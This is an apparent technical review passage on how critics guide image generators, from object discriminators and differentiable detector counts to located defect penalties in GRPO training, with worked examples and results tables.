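Johnson, Gupta and Fei-Fei (2018), in *Image Generation from Scene Graphs*, trained a GAN to generate scenes from a list of objects and the relations between them, such as a tree behind a sheep. The generator predicts a box for each object, then generates a 64 by 64 pixel image that follows the boxes. During training, it uses the annotated boxes of a real photograph instead of the predicted ones, so the position of every object is known.

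Two discriminators judge the result. One is a patch discriminator much like PatchGAN. The other crops each object's box, rescales it to 32 by 32 pixels, classifies the object as real or generated, and predicts its category.

The cutting and rescaling have to let the gradient through. Each pixel of the crop corresponds to a point in the image that usually falls between pixels, and *bilinear interpolation* gives it a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. If the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left pair to the right pair, and a fraction $b$ of the way from the top pair to the bottom pair, the crop pixel's value is

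$$V = (1-a)(1-b)\,I_{\text{top left}} + a(1-b)\,I_{\text{top right}} + (1-a)b\,I_{\text{bottom left}} + ab\,I_{\text{bottom right}}$$

The derivative of $V$ with respect to each image pixel is that pixel's weight. With $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. If the discriminator's gradient at this crop pixel is 0.8, the four image pixels receive gradients of 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Each image pixel's total gradient is the sum of what it receives from every crop pixel that was computed using it. Pixels well outside the box receive no gradient, so the gradient from a sheep's crop changes only the sheep and the background inside its box.

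Johnson and colleagues removed each discriminator in turn and measured the *Inception score*, which is calculated using a network trained to classify photographs. The score rises when the network assigns a high probability to one class for each image and when the predicted classes vary from image to image.

| Version | COCO-Stuff | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminators | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Patch discriminator only | 5.6 | 5.0 |
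| Object discriminator only | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Both | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Real photographs | 16.3 | 13.9 |

Adding the object discriminator to the patch discriminator improved the score on both datasets. On Visual Genome, the object discriminator alone did about as well as the two together. In the example images, objects were harder to recognise without the object discriminator, and small-scale artefacts appeared without the patch discriminator.

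The Inception score is a weak measure, however. StackGAN, an earlier system that generates images from captions, scored 8.4 on COCO, well above the full model by Johnson and colleagues. Yet when online workers compared 1,024 pairs of images from the two systems, they chose the full model's image as the better match for the caption 67.6% of the time.

### What an auxiliary classifier adds

The output that predicts the category is an *auxiliary classifier*, an idea that Johnson and colleagues took from a 2017 GAN by Odena, Olah and Shlens. The object discriminator sees only the crop, so without the classifier it would classify a convincing tree as real even where the generator should have produced a sheep. The classifier penalises this error by adding $-\log p(c \mid \text{crop})$ to the generator's loss, where $c$ is the requested category. The ablation removed both outputs together, so it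 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Auxiliary classifiers are known to favour objects that are easy to classify. Suppose 80% of the sheep in real photographs stand in plain view, and the classifier gives them a 0.99 probability of being sheep. The other 20% are half hidden and get 0.6. A generator that reproduces this mixture has an average classification loss of $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.51$, or about 0.11. A generator that produces only sheep in plain view has a loss of 0.01, so a generator can reduce this loss by leaving out half-hidden sheep.

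The real-or-fake output has the opposite effect. If every generated sheep is in plain view, the formula for the best possible discriminator gives such sheep a score of 0.8/(0.8+1), or 0.44, while a realistic half-hidden sheep would score close to 1. How much variety survives depends on the weights of the two terms and on whether the discriminator learns to detect the imbalance. The Inception score can't show how much survives, because it depends only on the predicted labels, and painting the same sheep every time would not lower a generator's score.

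The classifier also differs from the OASIS discriminator, which learns to label every generated pixel "fake". Here training adjusts both the generator and the classifier to make the classification correct. The generator could therefore draw sheep in a crude but consistent way, such as a white woolly texture without legs, and the classifier could learn to label that texture "sheep". Only the real-or-fake output would penalise this.

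### Faces and bodies in completed photographs

Later object discriminators worked on much larger crops. In *Structure-Guided Image Completion with Image-level and Object-level Semantic Discriminators*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN to fill holes in photographs, guided by a map that outlines each object. They found that with a discriminator for the whole image, the generator produced people with distorted faces and bodies.

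The system adds three discriminators to the original one. A *semantic discriminator* judges the whole image using both features it learns during training and features from CLIP, a frozen network trained to match images with captions. The other two are object-level copies of the original discriminator and the semantic one. At each training step, the system picks one object that overlaps the hole, cuts it out and rescales it to 224 by 224 pixels. The object-level discriminators receive this crop, along with the object's outline and the matching piece of the guidance map.

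Shrinking a large object this way skips some of its pixels, because bilinear interpolation reads only four for each point. Zheng, Lin and colleagues therefore enlarge the image and blur it slightly before cutting out the object.

The table gives their results for filling object-shaped holes in photographs that contain people. The second measure, P-IDS, is the percentage of completed images that a simple classifier rates as more realistic than the original photographs, so higher is better.

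| Training | FID | P-IDS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image discriminator | 9.38 | 6.38 |
| Also with a perceptual loss | 2.72 | 19.66 |
| Also with the semantic discriminator | 2.16 | 22.98 |
| Also with both object-level discriminators | 1.87 | 26.30 |

The perceptual loss made by far the largest difference. Judging objects separately then lowered the FID by a further 14%, and by 9% when the holes had irregular shapes. Both measures cover the whole image, which is often mostly background or untouched photograph, so they may understate changes to a face. Zheng, Lin and colleagues show the improvement in faces and bodies only with example images, which do look better but can't show how often a face comes out well.

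Finding a suitable score is hard. LPIPS, a popular measure of how different two images look, gave better scores to faded, blurry figures than to completions with more realistic faces and bodies.

### What a crop leaves out

The object discriminator receives only a crop around each object, so a perfect sheep floating in the sky passes. Rescaling every box to the same square also removes the object's size and proportions. A person squashed into a wide, low box looks normal again once rescaling stretches the box to a square. Designers therefore also keep a discriminator for the whole image.

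A partial remedy is to crop later. *Panoptic-aware Image-to-Image Translation* (Zhang, Ratsamee and colleagues, 2021) processes the whole image first, then cuts each object out of the resulting grid of features. Each feature summarises an area wider than its own cell, so the crop includes some information about the surroundings. The system also treats stretches of sky or road as objects.

All these critics depend on where the boxes come from. Johnson and colleagues used human annotations. Zhang and colleagues ran a segmentation network on the input image and assumed that translating a summer scene into winter leaves everything in place. A text prompt comes with no boxes, so they must come from a layout planned beforehand or a detector run afterwards. A critic that uses planned boxes can penalise a missing sheep, because the crop shows bare grass. If the boxes come from a detector, a missing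 sheep produces no crop and so no penalty, and the same is true of a sheep so malformed that the detector misses it.

Small objects are the hardest for a critic to judge. Enlarging a sheep from 9 pixels wide to 32 adds no detail, so the critic still has very little information. Johnson and colleagues left out COCO objects that covered less than 2% of the image, which at their resolution is about 9 by 9 pixels.

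### Turning a detector's count into a gradient

A detector can judge an image without a planned layout, for example by counting the cups. It proposes many boxes for "cup", each with a raw score $z_i$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a confidence. The count is the number of boxes whose confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, so it changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Suppose a prompt asks for four cups and the detector's confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.2, the count is three. Making the fourth cup a little clearer might raise its confidence to 0.16, but the count would still be three. The count's derivative is therefore zero, except exactly at the threshold, where the count jumps and has no derivative. The counting reward in *Flow-GRPO* avoids this problem because reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the critic.

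Earlier methods that needed a gradient used networks that estimate the number of objects directly, but these are less accurate than detectors when there are only a few objects. Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu (2025), in *D2D*, made a detector differentiable instead. They first replace the jump at the threshold with a steep curve:

$$f(z) = \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta(z_i - \tau_z)\big)$$

$\tau_z$ is the raw score that corresponds to the threshold, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. With the paper's value of $\beta = 300$, each box contributes almost exactly 0 or 1, so $f$ is very close to the true count but also almost as flat. The fourth cup's raw score is 0.35 below $\tau_z$, where the slope of $f$ is less than $10^{-40}$.

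Yoo and colleagues therefore use $f$ to check whether there are too many or too few objects, and a different formula for the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta(z_i - \tau_z)\big)\,(z_i - \tau_z) & \text{if } f > N \\ \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta(\tau_z - z_i)\big)\,(\tau_z - z_i) & \text{if } f < N \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the requested number. Multiplying by the distance from the threshold gives a function that is flat on one side of the threshold and has a slope of about 1 on the other. The example has too few cups, so the second line of the formula applies. The three clear cups contribute almost nothing, and the fourth contributes 0.35. The generator can lower the loss by raising the fourth cup's score, and the pull is equally strong however faint the cup is. When there are too many cups, the first line pushes down the score of every detected cup with about the same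 force. The formula doesn't select which cup should go, so that depends on which is easiest for the generator to remove.

Taking the gradient from the new loss instead of from $f$ itself raised the share of images with the right number of objects from 32.0% to 55.6% on the CoCoCount benchmark. None of the three direct counting networks tested did better than 40.0%.

D2D freezes both the generator and the detector, and passes the gradient through them to the random noise from which the image starts. A small network produces replacement noise, and the generator starts from a mixture of 20% original noise and 80% replacement. For each new image, D2D adjusts the small network for up to 200 steps and stops as soon as $f$ reaches the requested number. The generator itself doesn't change, so it makes the same mistakes on the next prompt. Yoo and colleagues mainly used generators that make an image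 in one step.

Changing only the noise helps keep the images plausible, as does a penalty for noise that is unlike ordinary random noise. With none of the original noise, the counts were slightly better, but patchy artefacts appeared.

The table shows the percentage of images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast open generator, that have the right number of objects. ReNO is an earlier method that adjusts the noise so that images score higher under models of human preference.

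| Method | CoCoCount (2–10 objects) | 1–10 objects | Two kinds of object | 11–20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 27.4 | 20.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| With ReNO | 41.9 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| With D2D, YOLOv9 detector | 52.8 | 36.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| With D2D, OWLv2 detector | 55.6 | 43.7 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

These figures come from CountGD, a different detector-based counter, so they don't simply repeat the critic's own output. People agreed with CountGD in a small study, where 22 volunteers counted the objects in images for 50 prompts. Their counts matched the prompt for 24% of SDXL-Turbo's images and 40% of D2D's. D2D corrected about 40% of the images that began with too many or too few objects, but it also made the count wrong in 27% of those that began with the right number.

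Much of the benefit comes from having a good detector and time to use it. D2D takes about 22 seconds per image on CoCoCount, long enough for SDXL-Turbo to make 45 images. When Yoo and colleagues used the same detector to pick the best of those 45, the chosen image had the right count 54% of the time, against 59% for D2D in the same test. On the benchmark with 1 to 10 objects, the best of 70 images was right 33.5% of the time, against 41% for D2D. The gradient therefore improves on plain selection, but by less than the comparison with a single image suggests.

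### A reward for following a layout

With GRPO, a detector's output can change the generator's weights without any smoothing. Zheng, Isobe and colleagues (2025), in *Layout-Conditioned Autoregressive Text-to-Image Generation via Structured Masking*, used it to train SMARLI, which receives a box and a description for every object. SMARLI represents an image as a grid of tokens and fills in some of them at each step. It already chooses tokens at random, so GRPO works without the added noise that flow models need. The reward for following the layout has three parts:

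$$R_{\text{layout}} = 0.5\,S_{\text{VQA}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{mIoU}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{prec}}$$

For $S_{\text{VQA}}$, a vision-language model checks whether the contents of each box match the description. The detector Grounding DINO supplies the other two scores. $S_{\text{mIoU}}$ is the average overlap between the requested boxes and the detected ones (here mIoU compares boxes, not the pixels of each class). $S_{\text{prec}}$ is precision, which falls when the detector finds objects that the layout doesn't include.

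Training combines the advantage from this layout reward with the advantage from HPS, a model of human preference. The layout advantage has a weight of 1.2 for tokens inside the requested boxes and 1 for tokens elsewhere. This localises the feedback only mildly, because a badly placed dog and a well-placed cat in the same image still share one layout score.

| Rewards | Colour | mIoU | Precision | ImageReward |
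|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 86.17 | 80.08 | 80.69 | 60.88 |
| HPS only | 83.96 | 77.79 | 77.89 | 76.62 |
| Layout only | 87.04 | 80.76 | 80.81 | 58.34 |
| HPS and VQA | 87.30 | 77.73 | 74.50 | 73.36 |
| HPS and detector | 85.61 | 80.70 | 80.88 | 73.05 |
| All | 87.35 | 81.31 | 81.84 | 74.81 |

"Colour" measures whether objects have the colours described, and ImageReward is a second model of human preference that wasn't used in training. Each reward improved roughly what it measured and often made something else worse. Training on HPS alone produced more attractive images that followed the layout less well. Adding the vision-language model's answers corrected the colours, but precision fell further, to 74.50. Those answers depend only on what is inside each box, so they don't penalise extra copies elsewhere. Adding the detector scores raised precision again.

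The full reward improves layout by only about one point on each measure in the table. The box scores aren't fully independent of the training, because Grounding DINO also selected the 895 test images used for them. To make the reward more reliable, Zheng, Isobe and colleagues trained only on layouts whose original photographs Grounding DINO had detected with an mIoU and precision above 0.9. The detector is therefore reliable on real photographs of those scenes, but it may not be on generated ones.

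### Easy to detect but still wrong

The layout reward on its own slightly lowered ImageReward, from 60.88 to 58.34. This drop isn't surprising, because detectors are trained to find a dog in a photograph even if the dog is blurred, half hidden or in an odd position. A good detector therefore ignores much of what makes a generated dog look wrong, and may give a dog with five legs the same confidence as one with four. D2D's loss is even less strict, since a faint cup stops contributing once its confidence reaches 0.2. A co-trained object discriminator instead learns to use such flaws, because any difference between real and generated dogs helps it tell the two apart.

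*TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) measures the two qualities separately. It tests how well generators draw vehicles, ships and other small objects in aerial photographs. Most of the objects are between 8 and 22 pixels across. The Detectability score combines the results of three detectors, which check whether each requested object is present, in the right place, and of the right class and size. A score of 100 means generated objects are as easy to detect as real ones. The Appearance score uses the features of a network trained on satellite images to compare a crop of each generated object with the 25 most similar crops of real objects of its class. It's a distance, so lower is better.

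| Method | Detectability | Appearance distance |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev with a layout | 72.19 | 0.886 |
| The same at twice the resolution | 75.43 | 0.902 |
| With more weight on objects in training | 81.14 | 0.887 |
| Also with more attention to the layout | 85.34 | 0.887 |

The last two rows show the improvements that Jeong and colleagues propose. Boxes cover only about 1.5% of the image, so the ordinary training loss hardly depends on them. One change triples the weight of the boxed areas, which raises their share of the loss to about 4.4%. The other makes the generator rely more on the layout. Together, the two changes raised Detectability by 13 points but didn't make the objects look any closer to real ones. Generating at twice the resolution improved one score and worsened the other.

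The two scores are related, since both got worse when Jeong and colleagues blurred real photographs or added noise to them. But the scores still diverged in these experiments, even though the generator never trained against a detector and so wasn't rewarded for favouring detectability over realism. Training on a detector's score does create that reward. Researchers have tested this with Grounding DINO, as the section on how image generators fool their critics describes.

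The same work points to a limit that no critic can remove by itself. In FLUX.1-dev, each cell of the grid that carries the layout covers 16 by 16 pixels, and more than half of the boxes in the training images are smaller than that, so these objects share their cells with their surroundings. Feedback with one value per cell would therefore reward or penalise a car and the road around it together, even if the critic judged the car correctly.

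## How are located defects turned into rewards for diffusion models?

An object detector can identify a generated dog without flagging that it has five legs. Researchers have therefore trained critics to detect flaws directly, using images on which people have marked what is wrong. These critics detect two kinds of flaw. An *artefact* is something implausible in the image regardless of the prompt, such as fused fingers. A *misalignment* is a mismatch with the prompt, such as a black cat where the prompt asks for a yellow one.

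### Maps learned from people's clicks

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a set of 18,000 generated images, most of them from versions of Stable Diffusion. Annotators clicked on each flaw, and each click was turned into a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The disk covers about 0.8% of a square image, however large the flaw is. Three people marked each image, and the average of their disks is the *defect map*, an image-sized grid of values for how likely or how severe a flaw is at each place. A pixel inside two of the three annotators' disks has a value of 0.67. The annotators also rated each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

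Liang and colleagues then trained a network to predict the maps and ratings for new images. On test images with marked flaws, the correlation between predicted and human maps was 0.556 for artefacts and 0.212 for misalignments (1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation). Misalignments are harder to predict partly because people disagree on where to mark them, as there is no obvious place to click when, for example, the prompt asks for a dog and the image has none.

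They compared these predictions with a gradient map from CLIP, which shows where small changes to the image would most affect CLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the prompt. The gradient map's correlation with the human misalignment maps was 0.015. This supports the earlier suspicion that the gradient of a single score does not locate faults well.

Liang and colleagues used the predicted maps to repair images from Muse, an image generator from a different family, by having Muse redraw the flagged regions. They also fine-tuned Muse on its best images, which they chose by predicted plausibility scores without using the maps. Six people preferred the fine-tuned model's images in 52% of comparisons and the original model's in 17%. The team left the use of the maps as rewards in reinforcement learning to future work.

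### ImageDoctor

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took up that idea. Its critic, a small vision-language model trained on RichHF-18K, first lists boxes around suspicious regions, then writes an analysis, and finally gives four scores. It also outputs two special tokens, one for each kind of flaw, and an added decoder combines these with the image's features to draw the two defect maps.

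The larger model improved the scores far more than the maps. Averaged over the four scores, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.586 for Liang and colleagues' network to 0.741. The correlation with human maps rose only from 0.556 to 0.571 for artefacts and from 0.212 to 0.225 for misalignments. Listing the boxes first did help with misalignments, since a version of the critic without that stage managed only 0.160, against 0.224 with it. (Both of those figures come from before a final round of reinforcement learning.)

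### From a map to a list of defects

A defect map can show that something is wrong around a person's arm, but not whether there is one flaw or two, what is wrong, or how much it matters. The size of its blobs also depends more on the fixed size of the disks than on the size of the flaws. For these reasons, *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the map with a list of flaws, with one entry for each, an approach called *Structured Defect Grounding* (SDG). Each entry has a box, a type (artefact or misalignment), a written reason and an importance from 1 to 100. A vision-language model can write this list as ordinary text, so it needs no extra decoder.

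In one example, the prompt describes a ballerina doing a star jump upside down on a skateboard, but the image shows her upright. The detector draws a box around her whole figure, labels it a misalignment and gives it an importance of 95. It also flags her face as slightly warped (importance 32) and the fingers on both hands as blurred or fused (22 for each hand).

To train the detector, Zhang and colleagues built SDG-30K, which has 30,096 images from four recent generators, about 7,500 from each. A team of 112 annotators spent roughly 1,085 hours on it, or about two minutes per image. They drew the boxes, chose the types and wrote short descriptions in Chinese, and two rounds of review settled disagreements. About a quarter of the images had no defects. (The next section covers methods that avoid this labour by sharing out one overall score, for instance according to the generator's attention.)

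Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, assigned the importance scores. It also expanded the descriptions in English and wrote the reasoning that the detector learned to imitate. To check the scores, two people rated the severity of 500 defects on a five-level scale without seeing Gemini's scores. Their ratings matched Gemini's level for 64.8% of the defects and were within one level for 97.2%. Only one person rated each defect, so the check doesn't show how closely people agree with one another about severity.

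### How well people agree on where the defects are

Zhang and colleagues measured how well people agree on where defects are. Sixteen people who had taken no part in the original labelling marked the 1,151 test images again. BoxF1 compares the two sets of boxes by pairing boxes of the same type. A pair matches if the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. BoxF1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes in both sets, so if each group drew 100 boxes and 28 pairs matched, it would be 0.28.

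Agreement was 0.278 for artefacts and 0.409 for misalignments. Part of the disagreement is about where to put the edges of a box. Two boxes of the same size fail the test if one is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, which for a small hand may be 15 pixels. But agreement rose only to 0.462 and 0.563 when an overlap of a tenth was enough, because people often disagreed about whether there was a defect to mark at all.

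The table compares these figures with those of the trained detector and two general-purpose models that were given only instructions. The last column gives the percentage of artefact-free images in which no artefact was flagged.

| Second set of boxes | BoxF1, artefacts | BoxF1, misalignments | Artefact-free images left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.200 | 0.307 | 7.6% |
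| SDG detector, trained on examples | 0.255 | 0.376 | 69.7% |
| SDG detector, also trained with GRPO | 0.263 | 0.387 | 56.0% |
| Other people | 0.278 | 0.409 | 77.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the human figures as an upper bound, but a version of the detector that skipped the written reasoning exceeded the human figure for artefacts, reaching 0.288. A model trained on one group's boxes can learn that group's habits, and so may match its boxes better than other people do. The human figures still limit how precise any such critic can be shown to be, because above about 0.28 this test can't distinguish finding defects better from imitating the annotators better.

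False alarms matter more for training a generator. After GRPO, the detector flagged artefacts in 44% of the images that had none, up from 30%. The detector's reward during GRPO may explain the increase, since it subtracted 0.8 for missing every defect in a flawed image but only 0.3 for flagging a clean one. Zhang and colleagues used the GRPO-trained detector to train generators.

The SDG detector is difficult to compare with ImageDoctor. On the RichHF-18K test images, ImageDoctor had a higher F1 for artefacts, 0.952 against 0.812, but this F1 measures only whether a critic can tell if an image contains any artefact. Since 926 of the 995 images do, flagging every image would score 0.96. For misalignments, ImageDoctor's maps flagged 14% of the affected images at the more lenient of two thresholds, while the SDG detector flagged 50% without having trained on that dataset.

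### Muting the flagged region

Both critics' outputs can enter GRPO, which otherwise applies a single advantage to the whole image. Guo and colleagues call their version DenseFlow-GRPO. In the paper, it adds a local reward to the overall score at each location, then compares the totals across the group one location at a time. According to Zhang and colleagues, the released code does something simpler. It computes one advantage $A$ for each image and uses the defect map only to scale the loss:

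$$\mathcal{L}(h,w) \propto -A\,\rho\,\big(1 - H(h,w)\big)$$

$H(h,w)$ is the map's value at row $h$ and column $w$, and ranges from 0 (no defect) to 1. $\rho$ is the probability of the generator's random choice under its current weights, divided by that choice's probability before the update.

For example, the four images of a waving woman from the first section scored 67, 61, 59 and 53, which gave them advantages of +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Suppose the best image has a malformed hand that the critic marks with $H = 0.8$. The factor $1-H$ is then 0.2, so training still reinforces the hand, but with a strength of only 0.28, compared with 1.4 for the rest of the image.

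Now suppose the worst image has the malformed hand. Training discourages the hand with a strength of 0.28 and the rest of the image with a strength of 1.4. The hand may be the reason for the low score, yet it receives the weakest correction, while the well-drawn face and background receive the full penalty. Multiplying an advantage by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but cannot change its sign.

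The generator can still learn about hands this way, though it learns little from malformed ones. Images with well-formed hands have nothing muted and score higher on average, so training reinforces their hands at full strength.

Guo and colleagues tested DenseFlow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which they trained for 1,300 iterations. The most informative comparison is between training on the critic's scores alone and training on both its scores and its maps. On the preference model ImageReward, the original generator scored 0.818, the one trained on scores alone 1.029, and the one trained on both 1.100. Two other automatic measures ranked the three generators in the same order. No people judged the images. If the released code produced these figures, muting flawed regions was enough to raise them.

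### Subtracting a penalty inside each box

Zhang and colleagues' method, BoxFlow-GRPO, lowers the reward at the flagged places:

$$R_D(h,w) = R - 0.5\,\sigma\,W_{\text{art}}(h,w) - 0.05\,\sigma\,W_{\text{mis}}(h,w)$$

$R$ is the image's overall score from an ordinary reward model, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores within the group. $W_{\text{art}}$ is the highest importance of any artefact box covering the location, divided by 100, or 0 if no box covers it. $W_{\text{mis}}$ is the same for misalignments. BoxFlow-GRPO then computes a separate advantage for each location by comparing $R_D$ there across the images in the group.

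In the group of four, $\sigma$ is 5. Suppose the second image, which scored 61, has a malformed hand with an importance of 80. The penalty inside the box is 0.5 × 5 × 0.8, or 2, so the image's reward there is 59. No other image has a box there, so the four rewards are 67, 59, 59 and 53. Their mean is 59.5 and their standard deviation is 4.97, so the second image's advantage at the hand is −0.5/4.97, or −0.10. Outside the box, its advantage is still +0.2, so training mildly discourages the hand and mildly reinforces the rest of the image.

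The next table repeats the calculation with the defect moved to the best or worst image, and compares the results with those from the released ImageDoctor code with $H=0.8$. In each row, only one image has the defect.

| Image with the malformed hand | Advantage at the hand, plain GRPO | With the loss multiplied by $1-H$ | With BoxFlow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (67) | +1.40 | +0.28 | +1.27 |
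| Second (61) | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Worst (53) | −1.40 | −0.28 | −1.49 |

BoxFlow-GRPO makes a small adjustment in the right direction in every row. The penalty for an artefact is at most half a standard deviation, so it reverses the sign only in images slightly above average. In the best image, training still reinforces the bad hand almost as strongly as the rest of the image, and much more strongly than it would with the muted loss.

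Images are compared location by location, so if every image in the group had an equally important box in the same place, all their rewards there would fall by the same amount and the advantages wouldn't change. Training would therefore not correct a defect that the generator always makes in the same spot. False alarms cancel in the same way if they fall in the same place in every image. Otherwise, they cause training to penalise sound regions.

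The penalty for misalignments is a tenth of that for artefacts because misalignment boxes are on average 9.9 times as large. Every location in the ballerina's figure loses 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05 standard deviations, because she is upright. Each location in her raised hand loses a further 0.11. The trivial flaw in the hand is penalised more per location than the failed star jump, but the box around the figure is about 160 times as large, so the pose accounts for far more of the total penalty.

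The two methods also apply GRPO's clipping rule differently. The paper's version of DenseFlow-GRPO uses the probability ratio of the whole image at every location, which Guo and colleagues found more stable. BoxFlow-GRPO computes a ratio for each location, so an update can stop changing the hand while still changing the sky.

### What happened to FLUX.1-dev

Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, for 500 steps at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, with groups of eight images. The overall score came from UnifiedReward-2.0, a general reward model for images, and the penalties from the SDG detector. They then evaluated images generated from DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, in five ways.

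| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | DenseFlow-GRPO | BoxFlow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (human preference) | 22.84 | 22.88 | 22.91 |
| CLIPScore (match with the prompt) | 0.912 | 0.945 | 0.915 |
| HPSv3 (human preference) | 11.75 | 11.57 | 12.14 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.877 |
| Probability of being a real photograph | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.228 |

All five measures come from models. PickScore and HPSv3 predict human preferences but involve no people at this stage, and the last measure comes from Forensic-Chat, which detects generated images. BoxFlow-GRPO was the only method that improved on the original model by every measure, though the gains in PickScore, CLIPScore and DeQA were 0.3% or less.

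The largest effect was on the images' probability of being real. It fell from 0.211 to 0.149 after ordinary Flow-GRPO, the whole-image method of Liu and colleagues, but rose to 0.228 after BoxFlow-GRPO, which used the same overall reward. One possible reason is that Flow-GRPO's images had drifted towards illustration and anime, as the examples show. DenseFlow-GRPO is less directly comparable because it used ImageDoctor's scores as well as its maps.

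It's harder to say how much of this came from locating the defects. BoxFlow-GRPO also adds a second critic trained on human-marked flaws, and it clips each location separately, which may keep the generator closer to its starting point. A run that subtracted the same total penalty evenly from the whole image would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

In one of two further experiments in their appendix, Zhang and colleagues varied the misalignment coefficient while keeping the artefact coefficient at 0.5. With misalignment coefficients of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.025, the probability of being real was 0.217, 0.228 and 0.226. All three are above the original model's 0.211, so this gain doesn't depend on a precise setting. However, only 0.05 improved all five measures, and this is less impressive because they compared the three settings on the same prompts that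 they used for the main result.

The other experiment used a different generator, Qwen-Image, and 1,200 training steps.

| Method | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Probability of being real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 23.03 | 0.969 | 10.90 | 0.843 | 0.230 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.62 | 0.923 | 12.65 | 0.868 | 0.177 |
| DenseFlow-GRPO | 23.14 | 0.941 | 11.07 | 0.764 | 0.195 |
| BoxFlow-GRPO | 23.16 | 0.965 | 11.05 | 0.852 | 0.237 |

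The last column shows the same pattern as before. Zhang and colleagues rank the methods by their average percentage change across the five measures, which is +1.1% for BoxFlow-GRPO and −1.2% for Flow-GRPO. The order of these two reverses if the fake-image detector is left out, with Flow-GRPO averaging about +4% and BoxFlow-GRPO less than +1%. Some of Flow-GRPO's gains may come from gaming the preference models, which scored its images higher even though the images matched their prompts less well and looked less real. Without human judges, though, we can't tell which method's images people would prefer.

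People did judge image repairs guided by the SDG detector. Zhang and colleagues gave the detector's boxes and descriptions to GPT-Image-1.5, an image editor, and asked it to repair the flaws. Two annotators compared these repairs with ones guided by ImageDoctor's maps, across 873 pairs. They preferred the SDG-guided repairs in 11.0% of judgements and the ImageDoctor-guided ones in 3.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. So the descriptions are somewhat useful as instructions, but this doesn't test what a generator learns from the penalties.

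### Changing only the flagged region

Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, used located defects in another way, to limit what training may alter. Their method builds on direct fine-tuning, the technique of Clark and colleagues that differentiates a reward through the last steps of generation. At each training step, the original model and the model in training make an image from the same prompt and the same starting noise. A critic marks the flaws in the original model's image, and the model in training then learns to maximise

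$$r(\hat{I}, c) - \beta\,\big\|(1 - M(\hat{I}_0)) \odot (\hat{I}_0 - \hat{I})\big\|_F$$

$\hat{I}_0$ is the original model's image, $\hat{I}$ is the new one, and $r(\hat{I},c)$ is the whole-image reward for prompt $c$. The mask $M$ is 1 in the flagged regions and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and $\beta$ sets how strictly training preserves the rest of the image.

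For example, an image might have three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, of which only the second is flagged. If the new values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the change of 0.4 in the flagged pixel adds no penalty. The change of 0.3 in the last pixel adds a penalty of $0.3\beta$, so that change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than $0.3\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, the method becomes ordinary direct fine-tuning.

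For artefacts, Xing and colleagues took both the reward and the masks from Liang and colleagues' network. In a separate experiment, they trained the generator to stop producing sexualised images for innocent prompts. The critic was a classifier with a single output, and they derived the masks from its gradient. Gradient maps can locate faults poorly, but these masks only had to cover roughly the right area, and Xing and colleagues smoothed and enlarged them. The generator needs neither the critic nor the masks after training.

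They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now an old model. For each experiment, they chose 100 prompts for which the original model had produced an obviously faulty image. Eleven people compared each new image with the original, and the new image counted as better or worse only if the votes differed by a clear margin. The table gives percentages of the 100 images.

| Training | Fewer artefacts | More artefacts | Worse match with the prompt | Less sexualised | More sexualised |
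|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 54 | 23 | 23 | 59 | 11 |
| Focus-N-Fix | 56 | 7 | 7 | 69 | 1 |

The first three columns come from the artefact experiment and the last two from the experiment on sexualised images. Focus-N-Fix reduced artefacts in hardly any more images than direct fine-tuning did, but made them worse in far fewer. In the second experiment, the share of images that gained artefacts or matched the prompt less well also fell, from 52% to 26%. Localisation helped here mainly by limiting the damage done by training.

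This is the most direct human evidence for any of the methods in this section, because both rows use the same reward and differ only in the constraint. Some of the improvement would have come without training, however, because when the original image is known to be faulty, a new image made from different noise would often be better too. This raises the figures for both methods, probably more for direct fine-tuning, which changes images more.

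On the full set of artefact test prompts, the constraint kept images closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.18 for Focus-N-Fix and 0.45 for direct fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues chose $\beta$ partly to keep this distance low, so the result confirms that the constraint took effect but is only weak evidence about quality.

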